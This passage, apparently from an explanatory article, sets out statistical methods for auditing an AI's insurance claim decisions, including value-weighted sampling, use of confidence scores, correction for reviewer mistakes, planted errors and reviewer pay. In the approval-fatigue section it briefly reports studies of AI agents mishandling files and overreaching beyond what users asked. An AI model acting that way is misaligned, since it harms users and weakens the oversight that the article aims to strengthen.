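*Z*ₜ is the taint, adjusted for how likely the draw was. *μ*ₜ(*m*) is the error that must remain in the unreviewed claims if *m* is correct. In that case *Z*ₜ equals *μ*ₜ(*m*) on average, which makes the bet fair. The gambler's money is then

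$$W_t(m) = W_{t-1}(m)\left[1 + \lambda_t\,(Z_t - \mu_t(m))\right]$$

where λₜ is the stake, negative for a bet that there is less error than *m*. The stake may depend on earlier results but not on the claim about to be reviewed.

The insurer wants to rule out $375,000 of error, so it bets that there is less. The table shows the results for two fixed stakes, ignoring the small adjustment made as reviewed claims leave the list.

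| Size of stake | Reviews to reach $20 if all are clean | Clean reviews to make up for an error with a 25% taint | Clean reviews to make up for a complete error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 30 | 501 |
| 0.5 | 641 | 28 | 147 |

With a stake of 1, the insurer needs about as many clean reviews as under the fixed plan. If it finds one error with a taint of 25%, it can continue and stop after 352 reviews in total, provided it finds no other errors. The fixed plan would have failed at 320. But a complete error almost bankrupts the gambler, who would have done better with a smaller stake. Shekhar and colleagues therefore adjust the stake as results come in, raising it when past bets would have made steady gains.

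How early the insurer can stop depends mostly on the size of its errors. If 0.39% of the dollars belong to wrong claims and the taint is always 25%, the insurer can rule out $375,000 after about 365 reviews on average. If the taint is always 100%, even the best fixed stake takes about 1,450 reviews, more than the 1,000 left after the key items. Partial errors take fewer reviews because the gambler loses less on each one and the total error is smaller.

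Being able to stop early means accepting a wider interval. Abraham compared intervals for samples of up to 30 items that each took one of a few known values. Gaffke's interval, which requires a fixed sample size, was 17–20% shorter than an interval based on betting. An insurer that will use all 1,000 reviews anyway should commit to that number and use Gaffke's limit. An insurer that has other work for its reviewers may prefer the confidence sequence, which it can update after each batch of claims instead of after every claim.

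Shekhar and colleagues add two refinements that suit the insurer. The total error is at least the error already found, and at most that amount plus the value of all unreviewed claims. The auditor can cut off any part of the interval outside this range without lowering the confidence level, which helps most when a few claims hold much of the value. If the insurer corrects each error as it is found, the auditor can also subtract the corrected amounts to get an interval for the error that remains.

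### Using AI predictions to choose and to adjust

Suppose a second AI predicts the taint of every claim. Ideally, each claim's chance of selection would be proportional to its value times its true taint, because every draw would then give the same *Z*ₜ, with no sampling noise. Nobody knows the true taints in advance, but Shekhar and colleagues show that predictions can replace them if they are known to be accurate to within some margin, such as 10%.

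Most AI systems come with no such guarantee, and selecting claims this way is dangerous without one. If the AI predicts a taint of zero for a claim that is wrong, that claim has no chance of being selected. As with refused claims, errors would stay hidden, and they would be the ones the AI fails to recognise.

It is safer to select claims by value alone and use the predictions only to adjust the results. If the claims drawn so far have higher predicted taints than the average claim, the sample probably contains more error than the population, and the method corrects for that. It estimates from the reviews how much correction to apply, and the correction shrinks toward zero when the predictions are unrelated to the real errors. The interval keeps its 95% guarantee either way, so bad predictions can waste effort without producing false assurance.

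### Evidence from simulations

Shekhar and colleagues tested these methods on simulated accounts. The simulations whose size they report had 200 transactions, some of them 10 to 1,000 times as large on average as the others. In half of the set-ups, the large transactions had taints of 40–50% and the small ones 0.1–1%. In the other half, these ranges were swapped. The target was an interval no wider than 5% of the total value.

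Selection by value gave narrower intervals than uniform random selection in all four set-ups tested, and its advantage was greatest when only a few transactions were large. Over 500 runs, it also reached the target with far fewer reviews. Uniform selection without the floor and ceiling required reviewing essentially every transaction. Predictions within 10% of the true taints saved more reviews when they guided the selection. When the predictions were used only for adjustment, they saved more reviews the more strongly they correlated with the true taints.

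They also used real sale prices from about 21,600 houses in King County, but the errors were artificial. They assigned arbitrary taints of up to 70% to a tenth of the houses, trained a model on those, and treated its output as the true taints for the rest. A second, simpler model then predicted these taints with a correlation of 0.71 or 0.82, depending on its type. Selection by value again did much better than uniform selection, and the more accurate predictions saved more reviews.

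The experiments included no human reviewers and no real accounting errors, although the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the work. Their target was also much looser than the insurer's, since 5 percent of $50 million is $2.5 million, nearly seven times the working limit. The simulated accounts contained far more error than the insurer's claims. The guarantee holds at any precision, but the savings might be quite different when fewer than one claim in 100 is wrong.

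Later papers use the same tools to check AI output and data labels rather than company accounts. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), an AI scores every case and people audit some of them. The method keeps one confidence sequence for the AI's average score and another for the average difference between the human and AI scores, then adds the two. It remains valid even if the choice of the next case to audit depends on all earlier results. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar method for expert checks of labelled records, where some mistakes matter more than others. It can check some groups of records more heavily, but every group with unchecked records must keep some chance of selection.

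## Using AI confidence scores to place reviews

So far the insurer has allocated its reviews by claim size. Many AI systems also give a *confidence score*, a number estimating how likely an output is to be right, and a separate checker can supply one too. The insurer can use these scores to find more errors to correct or to measure the error rate more precisely, but the two purposes require different allocations of reviews.

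Suppose the scores split the month's 100,000 decisions into 90,000 with high confidence, of which 90 are wrong (0.1%), and 10,000 with low confidence, of which 300 are wrong (3%). After reviewing the 500 largest claims and a sample of 320, the insurer has 680 reviews left. It would find about 20 errors by reviewing low-confidence decisions, compared with about three by reviewing decisions picked at random.

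### Ranking by expected loss

A list sorted by confidence alone puts a doubtful $40 claim ahead of a slightly less doubtful $9,000 one. To correct as much error as possible, the insurer should instead rank decisions by

$$\frac{\text{probability of error} \times \text{loss if the error stands}}{\text{review time}}$$

and work down the list. A 3% chance of losing $2,000 is an expected loss of $60, or $6 a minute if the review takes ten minutes. A 5% chance of losing $4,000 is an expected loss of $200, but only $3.33 a minute if the file takes an hour to read, so the smaller claim comes first.

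If the 680 largest low-confidence claims below $10,000 average $3,000, reviewing them finds 20 errors, the same number as reviewing 680 claims of average size, but corrects about $61,000 of error instead of about $8,000.

Reviewers should stop when the expected loss from the next decision no longer exceeds the cost of reviewing it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper, derives the condition for an output that has probability *q* of being right. Review is worthwhile if

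$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

where *c* is the cost of a review, *L* the loss from an error, and *r* the chance that an error remains after review. If a review costs $40 and reviewers miss nothing, a $400 claim is worth reviewing only when its chance of being right is below 90%. For a $20,000 claim, the threshold is 99.8%. No single confidence threshold therefore suits all claims.

On these figures, low-confidence claims are worth reviewing above about $1,300, and high-confidence claims only above $40,000. The insurer's 500 largest claims average $20,000, so it could skip most of the high-confidence ones among them if the scores are as reliable for large claims as for small ones. It would need good evidence of that first, because a few errors among those claims would be enough to reach materiality. A wrong refusal may also harm the customer by much more than the sum refused, and including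 that harm in *L* lowers the threshold for review.

Lonkar's fixed *r* is a simplification. If reviewers miss a quarter of the errors in the claims they review, the chance that an error remains depends on how likely one was to begin with. The expected saving is then (1 − *q*) × 0.75 × *L*, and the smallest low-confidence claim worth reviewing rises to about $1,800.

The AI reviewers that Lijo tested behaved roughly like this when they knew the true error rate. In almost every review they checked either no lines or all of them, and they switched between the two near the break-even error rate of 4.5%. At an error rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it led to an expected loss of 30 minutes. The reviewers checked every line in 54% of reviews at that rate.

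These calculations need the actual probability that a decision is wrong, and confidence scores often don't reflect it accurately. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, all eight models were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and reached 59.6 for another model. Instead of relying on the scores directly, the insurer can group past decisions by score and use the error rate that reviewers found in each group.

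### Errors that reviewers can't repair

Finding an error helps only if someone can act on it, so Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, multiply the expected loss by a score for how easily a reviewer could repair the error. They note that sorting by value per unit of cost is a shortcut for solving the knapsack problem, which is to fit the most value into a limited space. With hundreds of short reviews, the shortcut loses very little value.

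They tested the idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and their ranking left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with that budget. But with the evidence supplied, reviewers could repair only about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by their ranking. Ranking by risk alone therefore left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, and their ranking left 71.6%.

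The gain came from favouring errors such as wrong numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the table. In the one run that the paper breaks down by error type, answers that overstated the scope of the evidence were never sent for review. Weighted by severity, the errors left unreviewed were worse than under ranking by risk. The test involved no human reviewers and gave no credit for blocking an answer that nobody could repair. The insurer should probably give repairability less weight, since a reviewer who can't settle a claim can still stop a wrong refusal from going out.

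### What the corrected errors say about the rest

The PCAOB's rule against projecting from hand-picked items applies to these 680 reviews. Projecting their 3% error rate to the whole month would imply 3,000 wrong decisions, nearly eight times the true number. If the insurer picked the largest low-confidence claims, it can't project the result even to the other low-confidence claims, because large claims may have a different error rate from small ones.

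The corrections can still help the month pass. One $100 error in the insurer's sample of 320 put the upper limit on error in the smaller claims at about $430,000, above the working limit of $375,000. The $430,000 covers all error in those claims before correction, including any that the other 680 reviews find. If those reviews correct $61,000, the upper limit on the remaining error falls to about $370,000, and the month passes. This works only if the insurer draws the 320 from the full list, including claims it plans to review for other reasons.

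### Dividing a sample between confidence groups

The insurer can use the scores to estimate the overall error rate by *stratified sampling*. It draws a separate random sample from each confidence group, multiplies the error rate in each sample by that group's share of all decisions, and adds the results. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are badly miscalibrated, because they only determine which group a decision belongs to. If the scores don't separate right decisions from wrong ones well, the groups will have more similar error rates, and stratifying will make the estimate only slightly more precise.

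The insurer must also decide how many reviews each group gets. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews. Group *j*, with share *W*ⱼ of the decisions and error rate *p*ⱼ, gets

$$n_j \propto W_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

reviews. A group needs more of them if it is large or if its decisions vary, and a group in which almost everything is right varies little. For the high-confidence group, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.0316 = 0.0284, and for the low-confidence group it is 0.1 × 0.1706 = 0.0171. So about 63% of the sample goes to the high-confidence group, which contains only 23% of the errors.

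The table shows the effect of this for a sample of 1,000 decisions. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated number of wrong decisions. Drawing the 1,000 decisions at random, without using the scores, gives a typical error of 197.

| Reviews divided according to | High confidence | Low confidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of group | 900 | 100 | 195 |
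| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 148 |
| Neyman allocation | 625 | 375 | 144 |
| Expected number of errors | 231 | 769 | 197 |

Neyman allocation gives an estimate about as precise as 1,880 random reviews would. Dividing the reviews in proportion to expected errors gives an estimate no more precise than ignoring the scores. The insurer would find many more errors that way, but it would learn too little about the 90,000 decisions it rarely sampled.

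Choi and colleagues got a different ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions by stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits for each design. With 200 human labels (answers that a person has marked right or wrong), the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under allocation by group size and 2.41 under Neyman allocation.

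Ignoring confidence would have given about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not using the scores. Most answers fell into a few confidence bands, and equal allocation used many labels on bands with hardly any answers. The insurer's low-confidence group is also small, but its error rate is 30 times as high, which justifies extra reviews. A team that doesn't know how its errors are distributed is safer dividing reviews in proportion to group size.

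Neyman allocation also requires the error rates that the sample is supposed to measure. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them from a pilot of ten outputs per group, adding half an error to each count so that no group appears perfect. For the insurer, this pilot would find no errors in either group 73% of the time. The formula would then treat the groups as equally error-prone and divide the reviews between them in proportion to their size. Results from earlier months are a better guide when errors are this rare.

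Using confidence scores to place reviews improves the insurer's upper error limit much less than its estimate. Under Neyman allocation, a fairly typical sample has no errors among the 625 high-confidence decisions and 11 among the 375 others. Setting each group's limit at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold at least 95% of the time, gives limits of about 530 and 520 wrong decisions, or 1,050 in total. A random sample of 1,000 decisions with four errors gives a limit of about 920.

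Better ways of combining the groups would lower the 1,050 somewhat, but finding no errors in 625 reviews is still consistent with several hundred errors among 90,000 decisions. The scores are therefore unlikely to save many reviews for an insurer that needs an upper limit on its errors, as an auditor would.

### Correcting the AI's own estimate

Instead of using scores only to form groups, the insurer can start from the AI's prediction for every decision and use human reviews to correct the total. *Prediction-powered inference* does this with a random sample. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extended it to reviews chosen with unequal probabilities. Their estimate of the error rate is

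$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the AI's predicted probability that decision *i* is wrong, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise. The insurer reviews the decision with probability πᵢ, and ξᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. An unreviewed decision contributes only its prediction. A reviewed decision also contributes the prediction's error divided by the chance of review, so if that chance was 1%, the error counts 100 times.

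Suppose 390 of the month's decisions are wrong, the AI predicts 200, and each decision has a 1% chance of review. On average, the reviewed decisions contain 3.9 errors, while the AI's predictions for them add up to two. Dividing the difference of 1.9 by 1% gives a correction of 190, which brings the estimate to 390. If the AI had predicted 5,000 wrong decisions, its predictions for the reviewed ones would add up to 50 on average, the correction would average −4,610, and the estimate would still average 390.

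The method works for any predictions. Because ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the terms in *f*ᵢ cancel on average, leaving *Y*ᵢ. As in sampling by value, though, every decision needs some chance of review. If the AI predicted no errors in the high-confidence group and the insurer reviewed none of it, the estimate would average 300 instead of 390.

Bad predictions make the estimate less precise. For one month's decisions, its variance is

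$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Y_i-f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right)$$

so most of the damage comes from decisions where the AI is badly wrong and the chance of review is small. The best πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error in the prediction, which is Neyman's rule applied to single decisions.

In experiments on election surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès needed up to 80% fewer labels than a method without predictions. The insurer can't expect savings that large. If its AI can only distinguish decisions with a 3% risk of error from those with a 0.1% risk, adding the predictions to 1,000 random reviews reduces the typical error in its estimate from 197 wrong decisions to 195. An AI checker's predictions may also add little if it has already corrected every error it recognised.

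The usual confidence intervals for these methods also assume a sample large enough for a normal approximation, and the insurer's is too small. With 1,000 reviews under Neyman allocation, more than half of the samples contain no errors from the high-confidence group, and the approximation then treats that group's error rate as exactly zero. The 95% upper limit would fall below the true 390 about one time in six, instead of one in 20. Zrnic and Candès also describe versions that, like the betting method for value-weighted audits, don't need the approximation.

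If the insurer knows each decision's chance of selection, weighting by that chance also lets it use the reviews meant for correction to estimate the number of wrong decisions. Suppose it draws its 320 sampled decisions at random from the whole month and the other 680 at random from the low-confidence group. An estimate from the 320 alone would typically be off by 348 wrong decisions, compared with 179 for an estimate from all 1,000. The insurer still finds about 20 errors in the 680, but they involve less money than the errors it would have corrected by reviewing the biggest claims first.

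### When the scores are poor

An AI can be most confident in the decisions it gets wrong. If the insurer gives one of these decisions a one in 10,000 chance of review and then reviews it, that one error adds about 10,000 to the estimated number of wrong decisions. In most months the sample would not include the error, and the estimate would be slightly too low.

Zrnic and Candès limit the problem by mixing selection based on the AI's confidence scores with uniform random selection. If half of 1,000 expected reviews are chosen uniformly at random from 100,000 decisions, every decision has at least a 0.5% chance of review, so no single error found counts as more than 200 errors in the estimate.

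In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mixture. They first collect some labels, estimate how large the AI's errors are for different kinds of output, and pick the mixture that would give the most precise result. They also allow for mistakes in those error estimates, which moves the selection closer to uniform.

In one test, where a model trained on little data was used to estimate approval of a presidential candidate's messaging, sampling by the model's uncertainty gave worse results than uniform sampling. A mixture of the two methods did better than either alone. In three text-labeling tasks with GPT-4o, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method.

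The mixture is guaranteed to be at least as good as uniform sampling only when the sample is large and the errors are well estimated. The insurer would struggle to estimate the errors well, because 200 random reviews would contain fewer than one wrong decision on average.

Even good scores can lead to a poor allocation if the chance of review rises in proportion to uncertainty, as the last row of the table shows. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead learn from data how the chance of review should vary with uncertainty. They used chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts are in patients above and below 40. Random sampling would have needed nearly three times as many labels to give estimates about as precise as theirs.

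### Several tasks, several checkers

The insurer may want separate error rates for storm, theft and medical claims instead of one total. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) divide human labels among such tasks in proportion to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the task's importance, *c* is the cost of a label, and *A* is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. If medical claims matter four times as much as theft claims and are otherwise alike, they get twice as many labels. The method estimates *A* as the labels come in, so it needs no separate pilot.

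The savings varied a lot. On simulated data, the method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of more than 2,000 respondents and 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%, although *A* was about ten times as large for the hardest question as for the easiest. The gains were larger in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied. An insurer whose claim types are about equally hard can divide its reviews evenly and lose little.

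AI predictions also cost money, and a better model usually costs more. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing which models to consult for each output, how to weight their predictions and how likely a human review should be, all within one budget. They tested it partly on AI-written summaries of patients' laboratory results, with a small and a large language model as checkers. The method can give narrower intervals than using one model, but the gain depends on the models' prices and on where each model makes errors. The budget excludes the cost of having people label an initial set of outputs in full, which could be large for an insurer whose errors are rare.

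A checker can also replace human labels instead of guiding them. People first measure how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then use a formula to correct its verdicts on everything else. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels this would take for 56 pairs of models, one answering and one judging, on MMLU-Pro. The method needed fewer labels than checking random answers directly for only six pairs, and for none on MMMU-Pro.

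A judge with high accuracy can still increase the amount of human review needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the method would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. To be useful, a judge must be able to separate right answers from wrong ones. One that approved every decision at the insurer would be 99.61% accurate but would catch no errors. Newer models may judge better, but the insurer would have to test that on its own claims.

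Sometimes the insurer only needs to know whether the error rate is acceptable. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes between two rates, such as 0.39% and the insurer's working limit of 0.75%. For each decision, the procedure chooses whether to ask the AI, a person, or the AI first and then perhaps a person. It stops once the evidence is strong enough and limits the chances of false alarm and false assurance at any sample size.

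In simulations that varied the price of human review, this method cost up to 36% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving reached 39% when the test had to be more reliable. It was largest when human review was moderately priced.

These guarantees depend on knowing how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth. The insurer could learn this from a pilot in which people and the AI judge the same decisions, but a pilot containing 30 wrong decisions would take about 7,700 reviews, or five months of staff time. The relationship would also have to stay the same after the pilot, and it would change if the deciding AI and its checker began to make the same mistake. Prediction-powered inference is safer because it corrects for the AI's errors using reviews from the same month.

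## Measuring and correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Every method so far, from the 299-review plan to prediction-powered inference, treats the reviewer's verdict as correct. But reviewers miss some errors, which makes the AI look better than it is, and fault some good outputs, which makes it look worse. The insurer can correct its figures if it measures how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

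### How missed errors weaken a bound

Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers notice 70% of the errors they meet. They then report errors in only 0.7% of decisions, so a sample with no reported errors is more likely than the 299-review plan assumes. If reviewers find a share *s* of errors, the number of clean reviews needed becomes

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-sp)}$$

| Share of errors that reviewers find | Clean reviews needed for a 1% limit |
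|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 90% | 332 |
| 70% | 427 |
| 50% | 598 |
| One third | 898 |

If reviewers who find 70% of errors stop after 299 clean reviews, the result supports a limit of about 1.4%.

The larger sample works only if the insurer knows the average of *s* over the errors its AI actually makes. If reviewers misread an exclusion the same way the AI does, they will never report that error, however many decisions they check.

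### Correcting for false alarms

Suppose the same reviewers also report errors in 0.5% of good decisions. When 0.39% of decisions are wrong, they report errors in 0.7 × 0.39% + 0.5% × 99.61% = 0.77% of decisions. That is about twice the true rate and just over the insurer's working limit of 0.75%. In 1,500 reviews they report about 12 errors, of which about four are real. Most of the reported errors are false alarms because almost all the decisions are good, and the reviewers fault 0.5% of those.

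Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *r* is the reported error rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Here it gives (0.77% − 0.5%) / (70% − 0.5%) = 0.39%, the true rate.

The corrected estimate is right on average but much less precise. If the insurer estimates *s* from *m*₁ decisions it knows are wrong, and *f* from *m*₀ it knows are right, the variance is approximately

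$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

The table applies this to 1,500 random reviews of the month's 100,000 decisions.

| Situation | Typical error in the estimated number of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewers make no mistakes | 161 |
| *s* = 70% and *f* = 0.5%, both known exactly | 325 |
| *s* estimated from 50 known errors, *f* from 1,000 known good decisions | 457 |
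| No false alarms, *s* estimated from 50 known errors | 196 |

If both rates are known exactly, the corrected estimate from 1,500 reviews is about as precise as an estimate from 370 perfect reviews. In about one month in nine, reviewers would report fewer errors than expected from false alarms alone, so the corrected estimate would be negative.

Most of the lost precision comes from the false alarms, which the insurer can remove with little work by having a senior reviewer re-examine the dozen decisions that reviewers report each month. The correction then simplifies to *r*/*s*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) builds this simpler version into prediction-powered inference, dividing each correction by both the reviewer's accuracy and the chance of review.

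### How many errors people miss

A detection rate of 70% may be optimistic. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, collects other published figures. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words, an easier task, found 61.8% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. The insurer can't apply any of these figures to claims, but the spread among the radiologists suggests measuring each reviewer separately.

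Reviewers make mistakes partly because convincing output discourages checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes failed visibly. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. A reviewer's activity and confidence are therefore poor evidence of a good review.

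The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. If the insurer's reviewers can approve a claim with one click but have to fill in a form to overturn it, they will probably overturn too few.

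Psychologists described some of these problems long before language models existed. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge pointed out that people who only supervise a process get less of the experience they need to step in when it fails. Experiments on visual search showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies this effect in people looking for a rare type of blood cell. It warns that reviewers who all see mostly negative cases may miss the same positive ones, so combining their answers helps less than expected. The insurer's reviewers see about one error in every 256 randomly chosen decisions, so a training test in which half of the claims are wrong would probably overstate the share of errors they find in normal work.

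### Approval fatigue

People who approve similar requests repeatedly may stop reading them. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These are only reported cases, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

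According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), two companies that build agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and a third, Microsoft, argued for sending people only the uncertain or high-impact actions.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching actions. People who first wrote standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet let through about 60%. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me" and then said yes when asked, so 133 of the 148 overreaching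 actions that ran in this group had a person's approval.

The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts cause worse decisions. But 18 prompts shouldn't exhaust anyone, and people still approved much of what they should have refused. Some may have thought the extra actions were helpful. Clear criteria for refusing might have helped them more than rest would have.

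### Limiting the pace of review

Fatigue can still make extra review counterproductive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention as more items arrive, and finds that sending that reviewer everything is less safe than sending a selection. The result comes from a model, not from observing people, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen.

Suppose the insurer's staff find 70% of errors when they do 1,500 reviews a month, 50% when they do 2,500 and 20% when they do 4,000. In the low-confidence group, where 3% of decisions are wrong, they would correct about 32 errors a month at 1,500 reviews, 38 at 2,500 and 24 at 4,000, so 2,500 is the best of the three. These detection rates are invented, and nobody can look up the right pace for reviewing insurance claims. The insurer could find its own by varying the pace and measuring what share of known errors its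 reviewers find at each one.

### Planted errors

To measure *s*, the insurer can slip decisions it knows are wrong into the reviewers' normal work, without telling them which ones. It must also make sure that no planted decision reaches a customer.

If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *s* is 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 55% to 82%. The insurer should use the lower end when it calculates an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose reviewers find four confirmed errors in 1,500 random decisions. If they missed nothing, the 95% upper limit would be 0.61%. But the rate of reported errors and *s* are both uncertain, so the insurer sets each limit at 97.5% confidence, as it did for the two confidence groups. The limit on reported errors is then 0.68%, and dividing by 55% gives an upper limit of about 1.23%, or 1,230 wrong decisions.

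Imperfect reviewers therefore double the upper limit in this example. If the insurer plants 200 errors and reviewers find 140, the range for *s* narrows to 63–76% and the limit falls to 1.08%. Planting all 200 in one month would use up 13% of that month's reviews, so spreading them over several months makes more sense, provided the reviewers and their workload stay about the same.

All this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Invented errors are often easier to find. Transposed digits, for example, are simple to plant but may not resemble the mistakes an AI makes when it misunderstands a policy.

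Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. Suppose 60% of the AI's errors are easy to spot and reviewers find 95% of them, while 40% are hard and reviewers find 10%. Reviewers then find 61% of all errors, but 93% of the errors they find are easy. If the insurer plants a random selection of these found errors, its reviewers will catch about 89% of the planted errors. It would then estimate about 270 wrong decisions in a month that had 390. To avoid this, it needs errors found in other ways, such as through customer complaints, lawsuits or unusually thorough reviews, although these sources have biases of their own.

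Planting fifty errors among 1,500 reviews also raises the share of wrong decisions that reviewers see from 0.39% to about 3.7%. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting may make reviewers more alert, which is good for customers. But the measured *s* then applies only while the planting continues. An insurer that tests its reviewers every January and relies on the result until December will probably overestimate how well they catch errors.

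### Blind second review

A second person can check the same decision without knowing what the first reviewer concluded. If two reviewers each find 70% of errors independently, together they find 91%. But this is an inefficient way to correct errors. With 680 reviews of low-confidence decisions, reviewers would find about 14 errors if they checked each decision once, but only about nine if they checked 340 decisions twice. A second review makes more sense for key items, where one miss can cost $20,000, and for measuring *s*.

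Biologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method works for errors. If two reviewers check the same outputs and find *a* and *b* errors, with *m* in common, the total number of errors is about *ab*/*m*. In 1,000 low-confidence decisions with 30 errors, each reviewer might find 21, with 15 in common. The estimate is then 21 × 21 / 15, or about 29.

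This method needs no planted errors, but it fails if both reviewers miss the same errors. With the mix of easy and hard errors above, each reviewer would find about 18 of the 30, and both would find about 16 of the same ones. The estimated total would be about 20, so the two reviewers would appear to have found nearly every error.

The second reviewer also has to be blind to the earlier verdict, because agreement with a visible verdict can't show whether the reviewer would have reached it alone. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* distinguishes an "endorsement", in which someone sees a verdict and doesn't object, from a "measurement", in which the verdict is hidden. The paper's physician endorsed all 24 visible machine verdicts, but matched the machines' hidden severity grades on only 14 of 20 items. The two tasks were different, and the physician was one of the paper's authors. Hiding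 the verdict doesn't always produce disagreement, since the physician agreed completely with one of two competing AI methods on ten other blinded items.

Second reviews should include decisions that an AI flagged and a person then approved. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted review of payments in a US food-aid programme. Combining AI with ordinary review brought 27 jurisdictions to the target when reviewers corrected all the real errors that the AI flagged, and 24 when they corrected 60% of them. The combination was more sensitive to reviewers failing to correct flagged errors than to the AI missing errors, because only unflagged cases could get further review.

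### Paying reviewers to check

A reviewer who approves every decision unread is right 99.61% of the time. The insurer might pay reviewers for accuracy to prevent unread approvals, but Yin and colleagues prove that such pay becomes unaffordable as the AI improves.

In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* finds a share *q*(*e*) of its errors. The final output is right with probability

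$$1 - p\,(1-q(e))$$

so even perfect effort raises accuracy by at most *p*. If the reward is proportional to accuracy and reviewers care only about their expected gain, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complicated rules don't solve the problem. Under *any* rule based only on whether outputs are right, the required pay grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. This covers bonuses for passing ordinary random spot checks and for agreeing with other reviewers.

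Suppose an insurer's reviewer has to put in $5 worth of effort to check a claim properly, and checking finds 70% of errors. Checking raises the chance of a right decision by only 0.27 percentage points, so the reward for each right decision would have to be about $1,830 to make the effort worthwhile. That is more than three times the average claim. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the reward would have to be about $18,300.

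Yin and colleagues' solution is to pay a bonus for correcting planted errors. With a share *ρ* of planted errors and a bonus *b*, the reviewer chooses the effort at which

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

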